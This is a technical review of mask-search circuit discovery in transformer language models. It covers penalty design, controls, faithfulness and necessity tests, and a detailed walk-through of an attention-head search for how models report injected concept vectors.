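GPT-2 small has 256 MLP neurons for every attention head, so neurons make up 99.6% of a penalty that is a plain sum over both. This penalty weights every unit equally, but a head usually contributes far more than a single neuron, so a penalty that suits neurons is too weak to remove many heads. The problem is hard to see in the overall percentage of units removed, because a search that removes 90% of the neurons and no heads has still removed almost 90% of all units.

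Averaging the penalty within each type, as DiscoGP does for weights and connections, fixes this problem. The penalty on each head is then 256 times the penalty on a neuron, and removing 1% of the heads lowers the loss as much as removing 1% of the neurons. The node-pruning method scales the penalty for each type to between 0 and 1, then rescales across types so that a single weight controls the overall size.

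Averaging the penalty over a very large group of weights can make its gradient too small for Adam to handle normally. GPT-2 small has about 85 million weights outside its embeddings, so with a penalty weight of 1, the penalty's gradient on each weight's score is at most $3 \times 10^{-9}$. Adam normally adds $10^{-8}$ to its denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Because this constant is larger than the gradient, Adam no longer scales these steps up to full size.

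### A perfect score from a broken network

A search that removes units to stop a behaviour can do so by destroying the model, as SafeSeek's did without the straight-through estimator. If the search instead selects units to keep, the mask may learn the task by itself.

*Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models* (Wei, Dunbar and Penn, 2026) gives an example of the second problem. The researchers used DiscoGP to search HuBERT, a model that turns speech into vectors, for circuits that identify which of 15 vowels a speaker pronounced. Circuits from the pretrained model were right 89.2% of the time. Circuits from a version with random, untrained weights and a random, untrained classifier were right 77.3% of the time, compared with about 7% for guessing. The complete pretrained model with a trained classifier scored only 79.8%.

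Wei and colleagues emphasise the gap between pretrained and random circuits, which is evidence that pretraining contributes. But the random result also shows that a mask can reach 77% accuracy on this task without any pretrained mechanism. DiscoGP masks individual weights, which gives the search far more freedom to build a solution than a search over a few hundred heads. A good control for any mask search is to run it on a randomly initialised copy of the model, which measures how much of the score the mask could have produced alone.

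More training can also make a circuit worse. DiscoGP can search for weights first and connections second. For consonants in HuBERT, accuracy on new recordings fell from 83.4% after the first stage to 79.4% after the second. Accuracy also fell on several other tasks, though it rose on some. Wei and colleagues suggest stopping the second stage early.

If the target score is excellent but the model performs badly on unrelated text, the loss needs a term that preserves the model's ordinary behaviour. Reducing the penalty on circuit size will not reliably fix this, because removing even a few units can break the model.

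### What to log

- The number of units on, counted from the binary masks and separately for each type.
- Flips per update, along with the number of different units responsible. A few units flipping repeatedly are flickering, while flips spread over many units mean that the search is still exploring.
- The loss on held-out prompts with the final binary mask and no random noise. OpenAI's researchers rescale and shift the finished circuit's logits because its probabilities are often poorly calibrated, so record the loss before any such correction as well.
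- General ability, measured by the loss on ordinary text and a short test unrelated to the task. For a search that removes units, run both on the model without them, and read a few of its answers.

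## A search for attention heads from start to finish

In September 2026, Zou and colleagues published a study of how language models report tampering with their activations. They describe their mask search in enough detail to follow it from the design of the task to the test on new data.

### The task

Jack Lindsey introduced the basic experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026). He added a vector representing a concept to a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed an injected thought. Anthropic's Claude models sometimes noticed one and could name the concept.

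Yes-or-no answers to such a question are hard to interpret. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) found that an injection made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct more likely to say yes to any question, including whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. Asking which of ten sentences contains the injection avoids this problem, and the model answered that question correctly up to 88% of the time.

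In Zou and colleagues' version, the prompt lists ten words, each with a label such as a digit from 0 to 9. They tell the model that a researcher may have altered its internal state at one of the words, and ask it for that word's label, or "none" if there was no alteration. The text is the same with and without an injection. They compare the logits of the eleven allowed answers at the first output token, so the model cannot use its own earlier output as a hint.

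To get a vector for a concept such as bread, they take the residual stream at the end of "Tell me about bread", subtract its average over the same prompt with other English words, and scale the result to length 1. They then add this vector $v$ to the residual stream $h$ at one of the ten words:

$$\tilde h = h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert v$$

They tried strengths $\alpha$ from 1 to 8 at every layer and kept the most accurate setting for each model. These settings were layer 3 with $\alpha = 3$ for Qwen3-4B, layer 0 with $\alpha = 6$ for Llama-3.1-8B, and layer 0 with $\alpha = 5$ for Gemma-3-12B, counting layers from 0. The added vector is therefore three to six times as long as the activation it disturbs.

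They also screened the concepts, keeping the 300 words from the models' English vocabulary whose injections each model located best. They split these words into sets of 100 for training, validation and testing. When the labels were digits in order, Qwen named the right position for 48% of test injections, Llama for 72% and Gemma for 84%.

The results are for injections that the models report unusually well. Concepts from the bottom of a shortlist of 3,000 gave rates of only 1.7%, 21% and 18%. Random vectors of the same length did worse, at 0.8%, 6.7% and 0%, which Zou and colleagues take as evidence against a general anomaly detector. But they didn't screen the random vectors, so the comparison favours the concepts. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) found in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that four open models often reported an injection when a prompt had pushed them towards a concept instead. "Reporting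 a change" is therefore a safer description of the behaviour than "introspection" in any strong sense.

### What the mask swaps

The search doesn't zero any heads. It swaps each selected head's output between two runs on the same text, one with the injection and one without (the clean run). Write $z_i^{\text{inj}}$ and $z_i^{\text{clean}}$ for head $i$'s outputs in the two runs. There are two separate searches:

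$$\text{gate-on:}\quad \tilde z_i = (1 - b_i)\, z_i^{\text{clean}} + b_i\, z_i^{\text{inj}}$$

$$\text{gate-off:}\quad \tilde z_i = (1 - b_i)\, z_i^{\text{inj}} + b_i\, z_i^{\text{clean}}$$

Gate-on looks for heads that make the model report a position when nothing has been injected, and gate-off looks for heads that make it answer "none" despite an injection. In both, $b_i = 1$ means "swap this head". For gate-off, this reverses the usual convention that 1 leaves a head's output alone. The swap affects only the last position of the prompt, just before the model answers.

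The two runs differ only in the injection, so this replacement is about as clean as one can be in a search. A head whose output doesn't respond to the injection gets no gradient.

### Which heads can be selected

Zou and colleagues searched only a window of middle layers. The window starts at the layer where the residual stream at the last position first differs between trials that end in a position and trials that end in "none". It stops one layer before the ten injection positions form clearly separate clusters.

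| Model | Layers searched | Candidate heads | Ways to choose 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 17–23 | 224 | $6 \times 10^{38}$ |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13–16 | 128 | $1.5 \times 10^{30}$ |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21–28 | 128 | $1.5 \times 10^{30}$ |

To check whether the window mattered, the researchers ran another search on Gemma over layers 12 to 27. Layers 12 to 20 held 56% of the candidates, so a random choice would have put about 18 of the 32 heads there. The search put only 5 gate-on heads and 2 gate-off heads there. I estimate that 5 is almost five standard deviations below the 18 expected by chance.

 

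That supports starting at layer 21, but the check covers one model and leaves out every layer after 27.

### The formula and its settings

The mask is the top-k version of the straight-through estimator, with a temperature $T$ added:

$$m_i = \sigma(s_i / T), \qquad b_i = 1 \ \text{ if } m_i \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest}, \qquad \hat m_i = m_i + \mathrm{sg}(b_i - m_i)$$

| Setting | Value |
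|---|---|
| Starting scores | Random, mean 0, variance $10^{-6}$ |
| Temperature | Falls geometrically from 1.0 to 0.1 |
| Optimiser | Adam, learning rate 0.003 |
| Length | Two passes over the training set |
| Heads selected | Exactly 32 |

The starting scores have a standard deviation of 0.001, so every soft mask starts at almost 0.5 and the first 32 heads are a random draw. Adam's first update moves each score up or down by about 0.003, depending on the sign of its gradient. This puts the heads that looked helpful about 0.006 above the ones that looked harmful, several times the original spread. The random start therefore matters mainly because the first gradients depend on which heads were on.

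As with the Gumbel-sigmoid, the temperature changes only the slope in the backward pass, not which heads are selected.

The soft masks need not approach the binary selection as the temperature falls, although Zou and colleagues describe them as doing so. The sigmoid is centred on a score of zero, while the cut-off for selection lies between the 32nd and 33rd highest scores. If 60 heads have positive scores, all 60 have soft masks above 0.5, but only 32 are selected. The shared shift that Arora and colleagues add to their scores prevents this by making the soft masks sum to $k$.

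### The two objectives

Both searches use one number, $d$, for how strongly the model prefers reporting a position to answering "none". Let $o_j$ be the logit for position $j$:

$$d = \tau \log\Big(\frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=0}^{9} e^{o_j/\tau}\Big) - o_{\text{none}}, \qquad \tau = 0.1$$

With $\tau$ this small, the first term is close to the highest of the ten position logits, and never more than 0.23 below it. The losses, averaged over trials, are:

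$$L_{\text{on}} = -\log \sigma(d), \qquad L_{\text{off}} = -\log\big(1 - \sigma(d)\big)$$

The slope of the gate-on loss with respect to $d$ is −0.993 when $d$ is −5 and −0.007 when $d$ is 5. Trials that the swap has already flipped therefore influence the search much less than the rest. Neither loss depends on whether the reported position is correct.

The researchers trained only on trials where the clean run answered "none". For gate-on, the injected run also had to name the right position, and for gate-off it had to name any position.

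In each model, one or two heads, which the study calls router heads, help select which position the model names. During gate-on training, the researchers forced these heads to attend to the token just after the injected word, so that the mask would select heads for reporting a position at all rather than for choosing which one. They removed this intervention for the main tests, so the gate-on mask had to work in a different network from the one it was trained in, a kind of training-inference gap that binary masks don't close.

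### Why 32 heads

Zou and colleagues trained separate gate-on and gate-off masks for 1, 4, 8, 16, 32, 48 and 64 heads, a total of 14 searches per model, and compared them on validation data. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* instead trains one ranking and cuts it at several points. Separate searches take more compute, but they train every set of heads at the size at which it is tested.

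Swapping more heads tends to have a larger effect whichever heads they are, so for each size the researchers also swapped ten random sets of heads from the same layers. They chose 32 heads because it was the smallest size at which the learned masks clearly beat the random sets in both directions and in all three models.

The random sets are a fairly demanding control. In Llama and Gemma, 32 heads are a quarter of the candidates, so a random set of 32 contains eight of the selected heads on average. But at 16 heads, the selected sets didn't separate clearly from the random sets in every case, so the search didn't find a very small group that controls reporting in all three models. In Qwen, the gate-on effect was still growing beyond 32 heads.

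### Results on held-out trials

The test used new concepts, new lists of words and six kinds of label: digits, letters and number words, each either in order or shuffled. The researchers had selected the heads using only ordered digits. The table gives percentages averaged over the six kinds of label.

| | Qwen | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| **"None" answers** | | | |
| Injected run | 37.7 | 25.3 | 23.8 |
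| Injected run, gate-off heads swapped | 81.5 | 60.7 | 80.7 |
| Clean run | 89.4 | 62.8 | 87.8 |
| **Position reports** | | | |
| Clean run | 10.6 | 37.2 | 12.2 |
| Clean run, gate-on heads swapped | 41.8 | 69.3 | 62.6 |
| Injected run | 62.3 | 74.7 | 76.2 |

The gate-off swap closed 85% to 94% of the gap between the injected and clean runs. The gate-on swap closed 60% in Qwen, 86% in Llama and 79% in Gemma. Both swaps moved the answers in the intended direction for every model and every kind of label, so the heads' effect doesn't depend on the digits used in the search.

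The Llama results need more caution because the model often outputs a position when nothing has been injected. With shuffled digits, it output "none" on only 4 of 30 clean prompts. Its average on clean runs comes from 180 prompts and has a 95% interval of 55.5% to 69.5%, so the share of the gap closed is also uncertain.

Another experiment separated whether the models report a position from which position they report. The researchers set the gate-on heads' outputs to their values from an injection at one position, and the router heads' outputs to their values from an injection at another. The models reported the router heads' position in 38% to 40% of trials and the gate-on heads' position in 3% to 5%. The gate-on heads therefore mostly affect whether the models report a position, which was the aim of the training objective.

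The two masks share 18 heads in Qwen, 16 in Llama and 18 in Gemma, compared with about five in Qwen and eight in each of the others expected by chance. But almost half of the heads in each mask are missing from the other. A set of heads that can trigger a report also isn't always one that the model needs. When the researchers removed the injection's entire effect from the gate-on heads' outputs, correct answers with ordered digits fell from 48.3% to 1.4% in Qwen and from 83.7% to 2.6% in Gemma. In Llama they fell only from 69.3% to 49.8%, so other parts of the model must be able to carry much of the signal.

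### Comparisons the study leaves out

The study has no run without the straight-through estimator, so its results show that the search works but not that it works because of the estimator. The closest evidence is Arora and colleagues' comparison of soft and binary top-k masks, in which neither was consistently better.

Zou and colleagues also don't compare the search with a simpler baseline, attribution patching, which could rank all the candidates in one pass. Comparing its top 32 heads with those the search found would show how much the repeated updates add, which a comparison with random sets can't show. They also report only one mask for each direction and size, without repeating the search from other random starts. Some of the heads that differ between gate-on and gate-off might therefore also differ between two gate-on runs.

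The search covers attention heads only. In Gemma 3 27B, *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) found that ablating whole attention layers one at a time barely affected detection of injections, while ablating one MLP block cut the detection rate from 39.0% to 24.2%. That study used open-ended answers and a larger model, so the two studies' findings don't contradict each other. But a search that included MLPs might have selected fewer heads.

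It is also unclear whether the selected heads are specific to reports about internal changes. *How LLMs Are Persuaded* (Sun, Kong and colleagues, 2026) studied how misleading arguments change models' answers to ordinary multiple-choice questions. The heads it found to copy the chosen option are almost the same as the router heads: head 24 of layer 17 in Llama-3-8B, heads 29 and 31 of layer 24 in Qwen3-4B, and head 11 of layer 29 in Gemma-3-12B. Several gate heads also had sizeable effects in its experiments, including head 6 of layer 28 in Gemma, which had the largest effect of any head when the model had to choose between web pages. Swapping the 32 gate heads on ordinary questions that include a "none of the above" option would show whether they do the same job there.

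## Testing whether the selected circuit does the work

A mask search selects units to minimize its training loss, so a low loss is weak evidence about how the model works. The circuit may fail on new prompts, or the full model may do the task differently. Researchers check for these problems with several tests, but a circuit can pass any one of them for the wrong reason.

### The circuit alone

The basic test is to ablate everything outside the circuit and measure performance on prompts not used in the search. If performance holds up, the kept units are sufficient, at least with the values chosen to replace the ablated units.

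*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) ran this test on 75 circuits from Pythia, a family of open language models. It used five models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights. The task was to continue a repeated sequence of random words. The researchers used ACDC to find each circuit from 1,050 prompts, then tested the circuit on 225 others. In the four largest models, every circuit kept at least 80% of the full model's accuracy.

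If the masks are on connections, the test should keep only the selected connections. Many studies instead keep every outgoing connection of any part that appears in the circuit. Keeping these extra connections raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points in these experiments. Masks on heads or neurons avoid this problem because switching on a unit during training already switches on all its outgoing connections.

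Even a circuit that passes a strict test could be two mechanisms side by side rather than one. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) mixed prompts from two tasks in equal parts and searched for one circuit. The resulting circuit was faithful to both tasks, while a circuit found on either task alone was not faithful to both.

### The model without the circuit

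The reverse test ablates the circuit and leaves the rest of the model on. When Bayat Makou and colleagues did this for each of their 75 circuits, accuracy fell to 0% for 69 of them, and for the other six the model answered at most one prompt in 225 correctly. On tasks that compare two answers, such as the name task, a model that has lost the ability still scores about 50%.

If the behaviour survives when the selected circuit is ablated, the circuit may still be what normally produces it, with backup heads compensating for the loss. The behaviour may also disappear just because the circuit contains a part that every task needs. Ablating GPT-2's first MLP block, for example, would probably damage almost anything the model does.

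### Random sets of equal size

As in Zou and colleagues' search for heads, the result needs a comparison with random sets of the same size. Each of the 75 Pythia circuits outperformed 100 random sets of connections. This test is easy to pass, because connections drawn at random from the whole model may not form a path from input to output.

*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* uses a stricter control. It draws the random set from outside the circuit, with the same number of heads and the same number of MLP blocks. Matching the types matters because MLP blocks are only about 4% of the components in Llama-3.2-3B but up to 41% of a circuit. The paper then defines necessity as:

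$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without the random set} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

If the full model scores 90%, ablating the random set leaves 80%, and ablating the circuit leaves 20%, then necessity is 0.67. Circuits of heads and MLP blocks had clearly positive necessity on five of six tasks. On the sixth, Boolean logic, necessity was low even though mostly the same components recurred across prompts.

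*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* compares OpenAI's learned masks with ranking nodes by gradient attribution, which takes less compute and is a harder baseline to beat than random sets of nodes. The learned masks gave much smaller circuits at every target loss.

### Other replacement values

A circuit that works when the activations outside it are replaced with one kind of value may fail with another. Bayat Makou and colleagues searched for circuits using activations from altered prompts as replacements. When they used average activations instead, the circuits' accuracy on the kind of prompt they were found on ranged from 14% to 68%. When they used zeros, accuracy fell to near chance in the larger models.

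These failures mean that the kept connections are sufficient only when the rest of the model supplies something the two prompts share. They don't prove that the circuits are wrong, since substituting averages or zeros can also disturb the parts that remain.

In one of OpenAI's tasks, the model has to remember whether a variable holds a set or a string. The two prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so swapping activations between them leaves the name intact. A search that uses such swaps can therefore leave out the part of the circuit that copies the name to the end of the prompt.

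Causal scrubbing is an even stricter test. Any part outside the circuit must be able to take any value it had on the training data without harming performance, and values that supposedly mean the same thing must be interchangeable. OpenAI's researchers found the first requirement alone much harder to meet than a test that replaces those parts with their averages, and their circuits don't fully pass.

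### Unrelated abilities

The tests so far can't distinguish a circuit for one task from parts that the model uses for everything. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* tests for this difference by ablating the circuit for each of six tasks and measuring performance on all six. It covers five models with 2 to 4 billion weights and selects units with two attribution methods instead of learned masks. EAP-IG, a form of attribution patching, averages gradients over several steps between two prompts. RelP replaces the gradient with a different backward signal.

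| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Extra damage from a task's own circuit, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Extra damage from a task's own circuit, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |
| Share of one prompt's circuit that recurs on most prompts, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |

The first two rows compare the drop in a task's accuracy when its own circuit is ablated with the average drop when another task's circuit is ablated. For heads and MLP blocks under EAP-IG, the two drops were almost equal. Neuron circuits were much more specific to their task, except on the name task, where ablating the circuit didn't change accuracy at all. However, few of the same neurons were important from one prompt to the next.

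In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components appeared in the circuits for all six tasks, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. A search that masks only attention heads would leave those blocks intact, so it might find more specific circuits. A loss that penalises damage to other abilities should also help, but the paper does not test either change.

The choice of method affected which units were in the circuit more than the choice of task did. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23 (shared units divided by all units in either circuit), while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

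### OpenAI's weight-sparse models

OpenAI's *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025) makes the most thorough case for small circuits. In its sparsest Python model, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each of the 20 tasks requires a choice between two completions, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark.

For each task, a straight-through search looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, equivalent to giving the right completion a probability of about 86%. Nodes outside the circuit were held at their average value over the training text. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. Part of the difference may come from measuring size by the number of nonzero weights between the kept nodes, since a dense model has many more of these for the same number of nodes.

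The circuits also passed the reverse test. Ablating the few nodes in a circuit while keeping the rest of the model severely damaged performance on the task.

The researchers then worked out by hand how three of the circuits work. The circuit that closes strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early MLP produces one signal for the presence of an opening quotation mark and another for its type. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string.

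Their best evidence comes from a circuit that determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding tokens, and a second head uses a threshold on that average to detect nested lists. If this is right, a long list should dilute the average and make the model close a nested list with only one bracket. The unpruned model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment caused the opposite error.

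This kind of test is more convincing than another ablation score because it checks a prediction about the intact model, so it doesn't depend on any replacement value. But the researchers chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took about a day of work, including removing unnecessary nodes that the search had left in. Weight-sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability.

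### A replication that found shortcuts

A 2026 replication trained similar models on simple English stories and searched for circuits for three tasks. The weight-sparse models still usually had smaller circuits when size was measured in nodes instead of connections. The circuits also looked readable, but four further tests gave reasons to doubt that these circuits showed what the full model does.

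The most direct test used a nonsense task. The circuit had to predict "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, where the model would normally choose "he" or "she". The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is mildly reassuring, but the search had still built a behaviour that the model doesn't have.

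Another test compared attention patterns. In the full model, one head attends from the end of the sentence to the name, but in the pronoun circuit it attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the search kept only signals that are strong at names and weak elsewhere.

Some nodes also represented different things in the circuit than in the full model. One responded to male names in the full model but to female names in the circuit. Another tracked the first name's gender in the circuit but not in the full model.

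The last test checked how the circuits generalise. The prompts named two people of opposite genders, as in "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", and the answer was the pronoun for the first person named. A circuit can get this right by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite gender to the second person's. Of 100 searches that differed only in their random starts and data order, 77 reached the target loss. The replication tested those circuits on prompts where both people had the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, so it can't have been using the second rule, but many of the circuits gave the right pronoun a probability near zero.

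These searches set ablated nodes to zero because that gave smaller circuits, whereas OpenAI set them to their average values. Using averages might have given more faithful circuits, but a circuit for choosing a pronoun would have needed about 100 nodes. The results are therefore stronger evidence against pruning with zeros than against OpenAI's own circuits, and they aren't evidence against weight-sparse training itself.

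Normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the output, may have made the shortcuts easier. Ablating most nodes shrinks the stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever remains, and a few weak contributions can then determine the answer. Fixing the scale at its value in the full model made the circuits much larger. It improved generalisation in the larger model tested but worsened it in the smaller one.

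Like the earlier test on a speech model with random weights, the nonsense task is a cheap control for any mask search.

### Two circuits for the same task

If a search can build circuits, it may be able to build many different ones. Chen and colleagues tested this directly in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*. They ran DiscoGP's straight-through search on the connections of GPT-2 to get a first circuit $R$. They then searched again with an extra penalty on the connections in $R$:

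$$L_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \sigma(s_e)$$

Here $E$ is the set of all connections and $s_e$ is the selection score of connection $e$. The penalty discourages reusing a connection from the first circuit but doesn't prevent it.

This produced the two circuits mentioned earlier, which have 1,158 and 1,289 connections and reach 100% accuracy on the name task with everything else set to zero. The circuits share 96 connections. Chen and colleagues call this close to chance, but two random sets of these sizes would share about 46. On eight other tasks, pairs of accurate circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%.

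The two circuits differ much less in their components than in their connections. Their connections involve 68% and 73% of GPT-2's components, and those two sets overlap by 64%, compared with about 54% expected by chance. The low overlap between connections therefore doesn't show that a search over whole heads would find circuits that differ as much.

Both circuits also pass the reverse test, since ablating either one lowers accuracy to about 46%, roughly chance. This is odd if each circuit can do the task alone, because ablating the first leaves 1,193 of the second's 1,289 connections in place. Either both circuits need the 96 connections they share, or the second circuit works only when the rest of the model is off. DiscoGP's loss also pushes the rest of the model toward guessing, so the search may have included some connections in each circuit only because removing them disables the rest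 of the model.

Even without the overlap penalty, changing the random seed changes the circuit. One pair of runs had an overlap of 18.5%. Across 20 runs, the circuits averaged 987 connections and 99.95% accuracy. Of the 6,560 connections that appeared in at least one circuit, only 20 appeared in all of them. With the penalty, 11 appeared in all of them. The circuits do have some shared structure, because 20 random circuits of this size would almost certainly have no connection common to all of them, though Chen and colleagues take these results as evidence against a common core.

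### Three connections

The 11 shared connections together were over 90% accurate without the rest of the model's connections. Chen and colleagues searched exhaustively among them for a smaller circuit and found three connections that form a chain. The first runs from the input to the first MLP, the second from there to head 7 in layer 10 (counting from 0), and the third from that head to the output. With every other connection in GPT-2 set to zero, this chain gets the name task right 86.7% of the time.

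The chain probably solves the name task by counting names. It supplies the head's values but not its queries or keys, so the head attends equally to every token. Wang, Variengien and colleagues had found that in the full model this head lowers the scores of the names it attends to. The wrong name appears twice in the task and the right name once, so equal attention lowers the wrong name's score more. In the full model, the head uses its attention to pick out particular names, so counting looks like another shortcut that zeroing made available.

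Chen and colleagues also ablated the three connections in the otherwise complete model.

| Connections of the chain ablated | Accuracy on the name task |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Any one | 99.8–99.9% |
| Any two | 31.3–31.6% |
| All three | 31.2% |

The paper concludes that no single connection is indispensable. But the chain alone can't explain these numbers, because cutting one link already breaks it, so cutting a second should make no difference. The connections must also matter through other routes, which the paper doesn't identify.

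The three connections seem harder to replace as a group. When Chen and colleagues excluded all three, no search reached 80% accuracy. They then split the task by the order of the names and found accurate circuits for each half without the three connections. But splitting the task also makes it easier. The right answer is always the first name mentioned in one half and the second in the other, so a circuit can answer by position without detecting which name is repeated.

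Chen and colleagues conclude more broadly that a discovered circuit is one of many valid ways for the model to do the task. Their counting argument is that there are so many possible sets of connections that some very different sets must have almost the same effect on the output. They assume that each connection adds a fixed amount to the output, which is doubtful when a search removes 96% of the connections. The counting also shows only that two circuits match each other, and Chen and colleagues have to assume that both match the full model.

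### Are the different circuits really different?

Chen and colleagues don't think their results make circuit discovery pointless. They argue that the circuits they found are still causally relevant because ablating one destroys the behaviour. This argument is only as strong as that reverse test, which DiscoGP trains its circuits to pass.

Bayat Makou and colleagues make a stronger reply, which is that circuits can look different while doing the same computation. They ran ACDC three times each on common, intermediate and rare words. Depending on the model, circuits from repeated runs on the same group overlapped by 0.39 to 0.80 on average, and circuits from different groups were only slightly less similar. They then added the connections found for only one group to the connections common to all groups. These additions helped the other groups 81% to 97% as much as the group they came from.

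In every model above 70 million weights, the connections found for most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' accuracy. Those found for all groups recovered much less, from 71% in the smallest model down to 14% in the largest. Counting only the connections found every time can therefore hide a common mechanism, and Chen and colleagues' count of connections shared by all 20 runs has this weakness.

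Bayat Makou and colleagues checked whether their tests could detect a real difference by training small transformers to follow two rules. Direct ablations confirmed that each network used different parts for the two rules. Their tests then correctly distinguished the two mechanisms.

The two papers differ in method as well as interpretation. Bayat Makou and colleagues replaced ablated activations with ones from altered prompts, while most of Chen and colleagues' results come from replacing them with zeros. Two of Chen and colleagues' comparisons indicate how much such choices matter. One changed only the order in which ACDC visited the heads, and the other changed only the random seed for Edge Pruning.

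| Method | Setting | In every circuit | In at least one | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Contrasting prompts | 174 | 608 | 29% |
| ACDC | Zeros | 302 | 6,951 | 4% |
| Edge Pruning | KL loss | 226 | 787 | 29% |
| Edge Pruning | Loss on the right answer only | 35 | 644 | 5% |

Zeroing seems to make alternative circuits easier to find, but it isn't the only cause. Edge Pruning used contrasting prompts in both of its rows, and its circuits still diverged once they were no longer trained to match the full model's probabilities for every token. DiscoGP's search combined zeroing with a loss on the answer alone, the two settings that gave the most varied circuits. Chen and colleagues didn't combine their overlap penalty with a KL loss and contrasting prompts. That test would show how different two circuits can be under stricter conditions.

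Another useful test would be to ablate random parts of the model outside the circuit, instead of all of it at once. A circuit that the full model uses should keep working whichever parts are left on, while one that depends on everything else being off should fail.

### New data and new wording

Repeating a search on new prompts shows whether the circuit depends on which prompts were used. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, drew four sets of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for the same task and measured how much the resulting circuits overlapped. They studied attribution methods, not learned masks, and traced some of the variation to how EAP-IG scores a connection.

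EAP-IG moves the input from one prompt to another in $K$ steps. Write $a^k$ for an activation after step $k$ and $g^k$ for the gradient there. EAP-IG's score is on the left, and the score Wu and colleagues propose, called CEAP, is on the right:

$$\frac{a^K - a^0}{K} \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k \qquad\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g^k\,\big(a^{k+1} - a^k\big)$$

If an activation changes only during the last of five steps, EAP-IG still gives all five gradients equal weight, while CEAP uses only the last. Across the four samples, CEAP's circuits overlapped at least as much as EAP-IG's and were about equally faithful.

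Changing the wording had a larger effect. For subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the sentence templates fell into two groups, with circuits that overlapped heavily within each group and hardly at all between groups. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, because the task can be phrased in endless ways. In one case, they patched in a circuit from one sentence to make the model favour plural verbs on another, but the model favoured singular verbs instead.

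They also tested OpenAI's weight-sparse models and found that different templates still used different circuits, although these models have smaller circuits and might have used the same one for every template. The circuits for different templates overlapped more in sparser models, but on the quotation-mark task, their overlap with circuits for a different task rose by a similar amount.

The Pythia experiments show that low overlap between the templates' circuits doesn't prove that the templates use different mechanisms. Running each template's circuit on the other templates' prompts would be a better test. A mask trained on one template needs this check anyway before anyone relies on it for differently worded prompts.

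Faithfulness also varies widely from prompt to prompt, but Wu and colleagues consider most of this harmless. Their measure is:

$$U = \left|\,1 - \frac{Q_{\text{circuit}}}{Q_{\text{full}}}\,\right|$$

Here $Q$ is how much the preference for the right answer changes between the two prompts. If the change is 0.01 in the full model and 0.21 in the circuit, $U$ is 20, even though the two changes differ by only 0.2. On one sentence, $U$ was 0.27 for a circuit of 31 connections and rose to about 80 when the circuit grew. The most extreme scores came from prompts where the full model's preference barely changed, so reporting the difference alongside the ratio is useful.

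When repeated runs select different parts, one can keep only the parts that most runs select. Bayat Makou and colleagues did this across their three runs for each group of words, and accuracy rose by about five percentage points.
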